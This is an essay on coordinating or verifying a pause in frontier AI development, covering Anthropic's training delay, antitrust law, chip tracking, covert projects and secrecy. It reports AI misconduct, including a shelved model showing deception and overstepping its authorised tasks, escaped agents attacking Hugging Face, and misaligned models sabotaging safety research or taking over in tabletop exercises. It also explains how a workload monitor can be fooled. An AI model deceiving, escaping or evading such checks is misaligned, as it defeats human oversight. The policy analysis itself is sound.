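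In November Anthropic went further, with a six-week delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research. It also paused some model launches. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary. No competitor had to do anything in return. Amodei said the delay came from Anthropic's decision that it needed better security and alignment, not from a security incident.

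These pauses are temporary and cover only part of the work. The pretraining delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could settle this if they are allowed to report which experiments have stopped and how the chips are being used instead. Dearnaley thinks the essay also describes moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would matter more than delaying a training run if they stay there.

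### Whether anyone followed

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed the September proposal, according to Karpf. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

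This was a substantial commercial sacrifice, and it shows that a company in a close race will sometimes act on the results of its own tests. But OpenAI was responding to its own model's behaviour, and there is no sign that it acted because of anything Anthropic had promised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so it may have lost about as much time as Anthropic without any coordination.

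The only commitment the companies shared that autumn was the White House accord, which set no limit on speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and also covers board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the White House's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei credits the accord with recommending something like his embedded evaluators.

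It is too early to know whether competitors will match the delay Anthropic announced on the last day of November. So far, a leading company's call to slow down has brought polite agreement, and dangerous test results have brought short, separate pauses. Neither has led several companies to stop together, which would save the most time.

Karpf's more basic objection is that the company in front shouldn't set the pace for everyone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and reportedly telling investors that its potential market was worth over $30 trillion. If all companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its place. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. That gives Karpf good reason to be suspicious, but it is also why a leader might agree to such a plan. If a government set the limits instead, companies wouldn't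 need to trust Anthropic's motives.

### The antitrust problem

A joint pause might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices and worse products. Companies that agreed to delay better AI models would be withholding a better product from customers. A company may delay its own model, but it takes a legal risk if it arranges the delay with a rival.

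AI companies that agreed to pause together might violate antitrust law even if their aim was safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies would be making a very similar claim, though possibly with better evidence.

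Alaga and Schuett see antitrust law as an especially important obstacle to their scheme. They suggest that having a third party, such as a shared auditor, pass on the warnings could avoid some of the difficulty. This would work best if each company had its own contract and decided independently how to respond, because courts can find an illegal agreement even when competitors communicate only through a middleman. A law requiring the pause would be safer still, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal.

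Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

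To win, the subscribers will need to show that the companies had an agreement. Courts don't usually infer one just because competitors say or do similar things. But if the companies won because no agreement was shown, they would know only that they could praise a slowdown in public, not whether they could arrange one. Until they know that, their lawyers have good reason to keep them from trying.

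In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a precedent in computer security, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance could let AI companies exchange test results and warn each other about dangerous behaviour, which would cover the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

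A promise from regulators not to sue wouldn't fully protect companies that agreed to halt training, because customers could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. Congress could block those suits by passing an antitrust exemption. A broad exemption might let companies fix prices or shut out newcomers in the name of safety, so it would have to specify what they may pause, for how long, and who checks. Drafting those terms would take most of the effort needed to draft a law that simply required the pause.

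### Anthropic's reasons for staying at the frontier

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitments. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they clearly don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

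Amodei wants to stay at the frontier to keep authoritarian states from building AI first and to set an example for other developers. He also wants to stay because AI could bring enormous benefits, especially in medicine, which is why he entered the field. He believes the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

The medical benefits are a strong reason to want powerful AI eventually. The September essay mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and a long general halt would mean more deaths of that kind. But if Anthropic stopping alone would hardly slow the field, others would supply most of the same benefits without it, so those benefits are a weaker reason for Anthropic to continue.

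The argument about authoritarian states has a similar limit. If Anthropic alone paused for a few months, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. China could take the lead if all the American companies stopped for longer than their lead over it, or if a pause left them too weak to stay ahead.

Anthropic's influence over other developers is therefore its best reason to stay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so persuading others to adopt them isn't worth a faster race to superintelligence. He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can influence the others from second place, though less strongly. Anthropic could let a competitor train the next record-breaking model and still publish its safety methods, recruit good people and let evaluators watch its work. It would have fewer customers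 and less power over the industry, but it would put less pressure on its competitors to hurry and still be close enough to the frontier to study the dangers.

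## Whether a halt can be checked and kept

A company can stop on its own, but a government that joins a general halt will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Inspectors can search for chips, though not for forbidden ideas in researchers' heads. They could start at the few factories that make the chips, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that few companies have much of it.

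Most of the chips are in buildings that are hard to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government couldn't do in secret.

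### Finding the chips

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would begin by declaring where all their AI chips are and how many more their factories are making. Buyers would have to register and get permission to resell. Governments could then compare the declarations with the suppliers' records. If Nvidia had sold a company 100,000 chips and the company declared 80,000, it would have to present the other 20,000 or show who bought them. The two countries would move the chips they traced into licensed data centres, and each would send auditors to the other's sites.

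IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes visits by auditors as effective but too expensive to be routine, and outlines a cheaper check that could run between visits. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within four thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, unless someone has extracted the secret key that identifies it.

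### Showing that a site isn't training

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing, because the same chips can be used for inference (answering customers' questions) or to train the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow only inference at first, and permit training again once monitors could check it too.

One simple safeguard is to connect AI chips with slow cables. *Article VII*, a draft treaty provision on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that chips connected this way could run models but not train them. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while running a model mostly involves sending text. At one byte per weight, a full update to a model with a trillion weights would take more than a day over a cable that carries 10 megabytes a second. But engineers have found ways to train with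 fewer and smaller updates, so slow cables would probably delay training without preventing it.

Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves a site and rerun the approved model on a random sample of the inputs, which is one of the checks described in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026). If they tested one output in every thousand, a cheat who disguised 1,000 pieces of forbidden work as ordinary answers would have a 63% chance of getting caught, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99%. Inspectors would need either access to the model or a cryptographic proof that the site had run it, and such proofs still take an enormous amount of computing.

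Measuring the electric current a chip draws offers a way to check its workload without the operator's help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He taught a program to recognize permitted work, then tried to hide training from it in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training. When he alternated training with inference, it caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

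It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once. A more serious weakness is that the program has to learn from a recording of honest work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program can treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

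Astral Codex Ten thinks the technology needed to verify a halt could be ready in one to two years. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a pause on training today, before the technology is ready, would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification devices would let those data centres reopen. They would also be cheap. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would cost a few billion dollars to begin with and then 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

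### New chips and missing ones

The last step is to control new chips. Auditors at the factories would confirm that every chip went to a licensed site. This control would matter more each year, as better chips replaced the ones inspectors had missed. American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how securely those customers keep the chips.

Some chips would still go unmonitored. Kokotajlo puts the computing power outside large data centres at about 1%, while Scott Alexander writes that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. These figures measure slightly different things, since inspectors may know about chips in a small office and miss a large data centre. Both are guesses about an inspection system that nobody has built. The AI Futures Project thinks governments might get the unmonitored share down to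 0.1% if all went well.

### A project under a dam

To explore what a cheat could do with the missing chips, the AI Futures Project imagined the Chinese government building a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. The data centre uses smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. By then the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, half of them used for AI research, so the secret data centre has about 0.5% as much computing power as open research.

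Larsen gives the group's best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule holds for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower. An explosion that took a year in an open race would then take 36 years, or 12 years at the bottom of the range. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group's own estimate is more than a decade. A hidden project could go faster than its chips alone would allow by using methods that others had published or that spies had stolen.

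The most important assumption is that progress depends heavily on computing power. Larsen says most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. If a few good ideas are enough to reach superintelligence, a small project might find or steal them in much less than ten years.

Kokotajlo replies that anyone who expects a hidden project to succeed in two years should expect the big companies, with far more chips, to succeed within months. On that view, anyone who fears cheating should fear the race even more. This is a good argument for preferring a halt to a race, but it doesn't show that the halt would last long enough. If ideas matter that much and alignment takes 20 years, a two-year halt would only postpone the disaster.

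Governments might well try to cheat on a halt. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo recalls about four that ended with most data centres shut down by international agreement while the United States, China or both ran secret projects on smuggled chips.

### A limit that weakens every year

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the recent growth in models' capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the models took. Forethought's proposed limit of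 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any of those models.

Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assumed. The table takes a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow, and shows how much computation it would take to train an equally capable model with today's methods.

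| Years after the limit begins | If efficiency triples each year | If it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

At the faster rate, a developer who obeyed the limit could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in a little over two and a half years. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it by five-sixths every year. After five years it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 running at half its top speed could do that much computation in a day and a half, and no inspector could find every such chip.

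These rates come from a period when companies were spending enormous sums on research. During a halt, fewer people would be looking for better methods, and they would have fewer chips for experiments. If progress fell to a tenth of its present pace, the two and a half years would become about 26. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limiting how many chips researchers can use would therefore also slow the discovery of methods that make small training runs dangerous, so it would stay effective longer than a limit on the size of a run.

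### If the halt breaks

A halt can also fail suddenly, and developers could then use all the chips made during it. Kokotajlo thinks that after a few years the world could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. By Larsen's rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two months with ten times the chips, or ten days with a hundred times, leaving people very little time to notice a mistake.

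To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would put each country's new data centres where the other could seize them, and make each new chip stop working unless it regularly received a code from the rival country. The group proposes both because politicians might not trust a mechanism that hackers could defeat. Seizing a site abroad is also less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington or Beijing. If Canada or Mongolia refused to host the data centres, Kokotajlo expects other countries would volunteer, since they would gain money and some power over how AI develops.

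In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez objects that a government might not dare to use this power. If the United States destroyed China's chips, China would destroy America's, and by then both economies would depend on their chips. Nuclear deterrence is more credible because a country under nuclear attack has much less to lose by retaliating.

Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to badly hurt the country that does it, so that no government does it over a tariff. He accepts that a country could then get away with something only moderately frightening. In his example, a new American president favours AI, and companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this, but not enough to wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety. He is probably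 right, but those governments would be accepting a faster intelligence explosion than the one they had agreed to prevent.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's criticism of the plan, would stop data centre construction but let methods keep improving. If the deal broke down, developers would need years of building before they could use much more computing power. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version. He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent a method, and because extra chips would let developers use designs that are safer but less efficient. Davidson's version would also give a hidden project more methods to copy.

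### How earlier agreements failed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them in institutes that claimed to be doing civilian medical research. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

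A hidden AI project would in one respect be easier to find than a germ laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory, because half a million chips probably need hundreds of megawatts of electricity. But the Soviet case suggests that relying on whistleblowers would be risky. Thousands of people knew that secret, and it still lasted more than 15 years, longer than the AI Futures Project thinks a covert AI project might need.

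New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections worked for nine years, stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 after a change of president. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and within a few years it needed only weeks.

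Better inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they couldn't have saved the other two agreements, which ended because a government no longer wanted them. A government also abandoned a deal in the AI Futures Project's exercises. In about two of the ten or so games that began with a deal like its Plan A, players restricted computing power without monitoring how anyone used it. In the one Kokotajlo describes most fully, players made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI systems took over. A halt therefore has to survive several elections, and it matters what researchers achieve before an election ends it.

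### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

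Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written agreement on these terms would not have limited training or let an inspector into a data centre.

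The dialogue could still be useful. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. American and Chinese engineers could test a power sensor together without committing either government to a halt. That would save time later, because the devices might take years to develop and leaders may not want a halt until they are badly frightened.

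### Checking one project or none

If nobody may train frontier models, every large training run is a violation, and inspectors only have to show that chips are switched off or running approved models. Lui thinks such checks could support a worldwide pause on training, but that it is probably harder to verify that permitted training stays within agreed limits. A halt that exempts a single project needs both kinds of check, the first for everyone else and the second for the project.

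| What inspectors must check | Nobody continues | One project continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data centres | They run only approved models | The same |
| The frontier site | No such site exists | Training keeps to the agreed size, methods and pace |
| New chips | All go to declared sites | The same, and the project gets no more than its share |
| Research | Nobody is improving frontier methods | Nobody outside the project is, and its methods don't leak |

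Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* aims to make several claims provable, including that training follows "some agreed training code and data". A single project would need inspectors on site all the time. Kokotajlo worries that if auditors visited monthly, staff would know they had a month before the next visit. He also worries that developers could disguise dangerous training as alignment research, and that only an expert would recognise the disguise.

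A slowdown that lets companies do some research would need even more checking. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips requires verified reports on how companies use them, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job, separate the work that makes models more capable from everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

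Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, where a company reduces capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. It would be far too inaccurate to verify a halt, in which the share spent on forbidden work should be zero.

Letting a single project continue has one great advantage over a complete halt, which is that inspectors can miss more. If a covert project seemed to be catching up, the permitted one could go a little faster, although some of its methods would probably leak to the covert one. If nobody continues, even a very slow covert project will eventually pass the frontier, so inspectors have to find almost everything for as long as the halt lasts. If the permitted project were American, a few missing chips in China would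 be tolerable, but China would want its own inspectors inside the American site, where they could learn the methods that give the project its lead.

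## What secrecy protects and what it hides

A single project that kept foreign inspectors out to protect its methods would give other countries little reason to keep their own frontier work halted. Whether it can let inspectors in depends on what it needs to hide. A developer can keep four things secret: its model weights, its research methods, how capable its best model is, and whether it is doing frontier work at all.

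A thief who copies the weights can run the model the same day. Someone who learns the methods still needs chips, data and months of training, but can then build better models. News of what a model can do gives rivals much less practical help, though it may frighten them or show them which approach is worth trying.

| What a developer could hide | Single project during a halt | Leading-lab race | Many developers in the open |
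|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, even from the developers' own researchers |
| Methods | Hidden, so that covert projects can't use them | Hidden, to preserve the lead | Published |
| Present capability | Visible to the countries that stopped | Often hidden, though a joint slowdown needs it to be visible | Published |
| Existence of the project | Known to everyone | Known, though companies may hide particular models | Known to everyone |

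Companies racing to build frontier AI have to show each other how advanced their models are if they want to slow down together, but knowing that a rival is close can also make a leader more reckless.

### How a lead leaks away

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined the five-level security scale Belfield used. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. The possible attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded governments.

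The leading companies' security may still be below level three, and even level three wouldn't keep out a determined state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level three. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. A company that paused development to use up a two-month lead might therefore have no lead over a government that had already stolen its best model.

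Methods are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. Methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a researcher can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND nevertheless considers the problem manageable, and thinks most frontier developers may already take the simpler precautions. Some methods also leak more easily than others. A researcher can explain a new model design in conversation, but can't pass on a huge library of practice tasks or software tuned to one company's chips that way.

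A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the first model's answers (distillation). Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account, which a busy customer might easily send.

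In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of making distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. The companies allegedly send requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" to disguise where the requests come from. The agencies advise American developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to alter the answers they give suspected copiers so that models trained on those answers learn less. Customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers.

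EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. But a follower can stay close behind by copying for as long as the leader sells its best model, and the surest defence is to sell an older model and keep the newest for internal use.

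### Openness and the option to pause

Publishing methods would shorten a lead even more. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI developers kept sharing their algorithms and code, as most leading ones then did, they would differ mainly in their chips and data. He therefore expected several to approach superintelligence at about the same time.

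Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. With competitors right behind, a careful developer would lose its lead by doing this work, or by using a safety method that made its AI much slower. And if many developers were close to the frontier, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. This is the best argument for keeping methods secret, and it supports both the single project and the leading-lab race.

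Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques and discuss risks openly, provided this didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a project's goals, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but can intensify the race.

He also thought outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because a developer soon finds out whether its AI works but can more easily deceive itself about whether the AI is safe.

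One compromise is to publish while dangerous AI is far off and stop publishing later. OpenAI, which began with openness as part of its identity, has done roughly this. Bostrom had already warned that a developer that can stop publishing at the critical moment hasn't made a credible promise to share what it builds.

### Models the public hasn't seen

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines what happens between building a model and releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public. A company has good reason to use a model internally first, because the model can speed up the company's research while competitors cannot copy it. But the company may use weaker safeguards internally than it would for customers.

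Testing a model just before release comes too late to catch the dangers of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such tests to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main risk is to the consumer, but an AI system can do harm while still inside the company. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model working on AI research could manipulate safety studies, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data for its successors.

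A model can also harm outsiders who have never heard of it. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not reveal that its models were responsible until days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that people were still asking OpenAI for more details on 23 July and that the FBI declined to comment.

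Secrecy also limits who can learn from a mistake. If one company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their aims, its competitors will keep using the method until the company tells them. But explaining the discovery might require the company to reveal how it trains its own models.

California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice also asks them to describe how they use their models. But neither specifies exactly what developers must disclose about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose concrete questions, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that a company could intensify the race by revealing that it had moved a lot of computing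 power to internal research. They therefore recommend that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

Outside review can work. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the organization has also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

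But the reviewers see only what the companies choose to show them. Ajeya Cotra recalls in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question by showing an obvious connection to misalignment risk. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss them, because the companies could still demand redactions. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

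A secret AGI project might have even fewer people checking it. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would have strong incentives to believe that everything was fine, and few independent colleagues to tell them otherwise.

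Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to learn what is happening whether or not the American public does. This is a good reason not to hide a project from the public just to keep it from China. The argument is weaker when the rivals are other American companies, which don't have an intelligence service and might learn a great deal from a public announcement.

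### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project and Cotra would prefer total research transparency. Anyone could see the code, experiments and model designs that a company's researchers see, and could pay for computing time to run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

The AI Futures Project proposes to keep model weights from leaking by limiting the data that leaves a research data centre to about a megabyte a second and copying all of it to a public record. A model with a trillion one-byte weights could still leak in about 12 days at that speed, so the limit would protect it only if someone noticed the weights in the record.

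Planned Obsolescence emphasises that scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which information would matter, and could discuss what they found with anyone. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could point out dangerous practices as they happened. When critics complained that a small elite would decide which research to allow, the AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the evidence behind any ban would be public.

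If all research were public, companies would also have less reason to look for risky shortcuts. A company might now develop a model whose reasoning people can't read because it fears that a competitor will do so first. With public research, it would see the competitor's attempt and could copy anything that worked. Being first would still bring some advantage, since copying takes time. But publicity might discourage a company from running safety tests that could embarrass it.

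The most serious objection is that nobody can take back a published method. In *AI 2040*, a company comes close to building AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because of the transparency rules, people all over the world notice and argue about whether to allow it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Governments could ban further work on the idea, but covert researchers would still know about it.

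The effect of publishing research depends on how well secrecy would work. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of progress in methods would leak under total research transparency. If researchers worked inside guarded sites but could go home, it expects about 47% to leak, because they would remember what they had learned. If they had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside, it expects about 14% to leak. The group says it lacks security expertise, but if it is roughly right, only very strict confinement would keep leakage low.

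The group recommends publication because it fears badly informed regulation more than covert projects. That is reasonable as long as dangerous AI needs enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors can find. But if someone discovered how to build it on a few hundred chips, publishing the method would be disastrous. Cotra also concedes that the proposal would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system relying on outside auditors.

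### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments so that people learned only what their jobs required. Tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium, and most didn't know what it was for until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Officials told a few leaders of Congress about the bomb in 1944, but most members found out from the news after the bombing.

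The compartments also hid dangers from workers. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found that workers could have set off a nuclear chain reaction by accident, because nobody had told them how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place. According to Richard Feynman, another physicist on the project, the army was reluctant to explain. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted that the plant couldn't be safe unless its staff understood the risk.

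Oppenheimer also persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across departments, since they could hardly have designed the bomb otherwise. Two of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy of it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

Secrecy even helped to reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A country that hides its research may therefore alert its rivals to it.

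The AI Futures Project observes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The secrecy therefore worked best against people who might have questioned the project's cost or purpose. But it also delayed the Soviet Union somewhat. Even with the stolen design, Soviet engineers needed four years after Hiroshima to obtain enough uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. Stolen AI methods would likewise be of limited use to a country without enough chips. Stolen weights would be more like a finished bomb that the thief could copy.

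Today's AI companies can't keep secrets the way the Manhattan Project did. Everyone knows they exist, they sell access to their models, and their employees can leave for a competitor. They most resemble the Manhattan Project in how long the public and most lawmakers may wait to learn what the newest systems can do. A government-led AI project could impose much stricter secrecy, with background checks and criminal penalties, so it would be more likely to repeat the Manhattan Project's mistakes.

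Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. A few of them did the calculations and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation". AI researchers have nothing comparable to the physicists' well-tested equations, so they have more need of outsiders to check their reasoning.

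### How a single project could reassure those who stopped

Countries that had halted their own frontier AI work for a single project would want regular evidence that it was no further ahead than it had promised. The project could let foreign experts test its newest model without showing them how it was trained. Their tests might need thousands of questions, while the distillation campaigns against Claude, which collected its answers to train other models, used millions. The experts would therefore learn a lot about the model's abilities but get little material for copying it.

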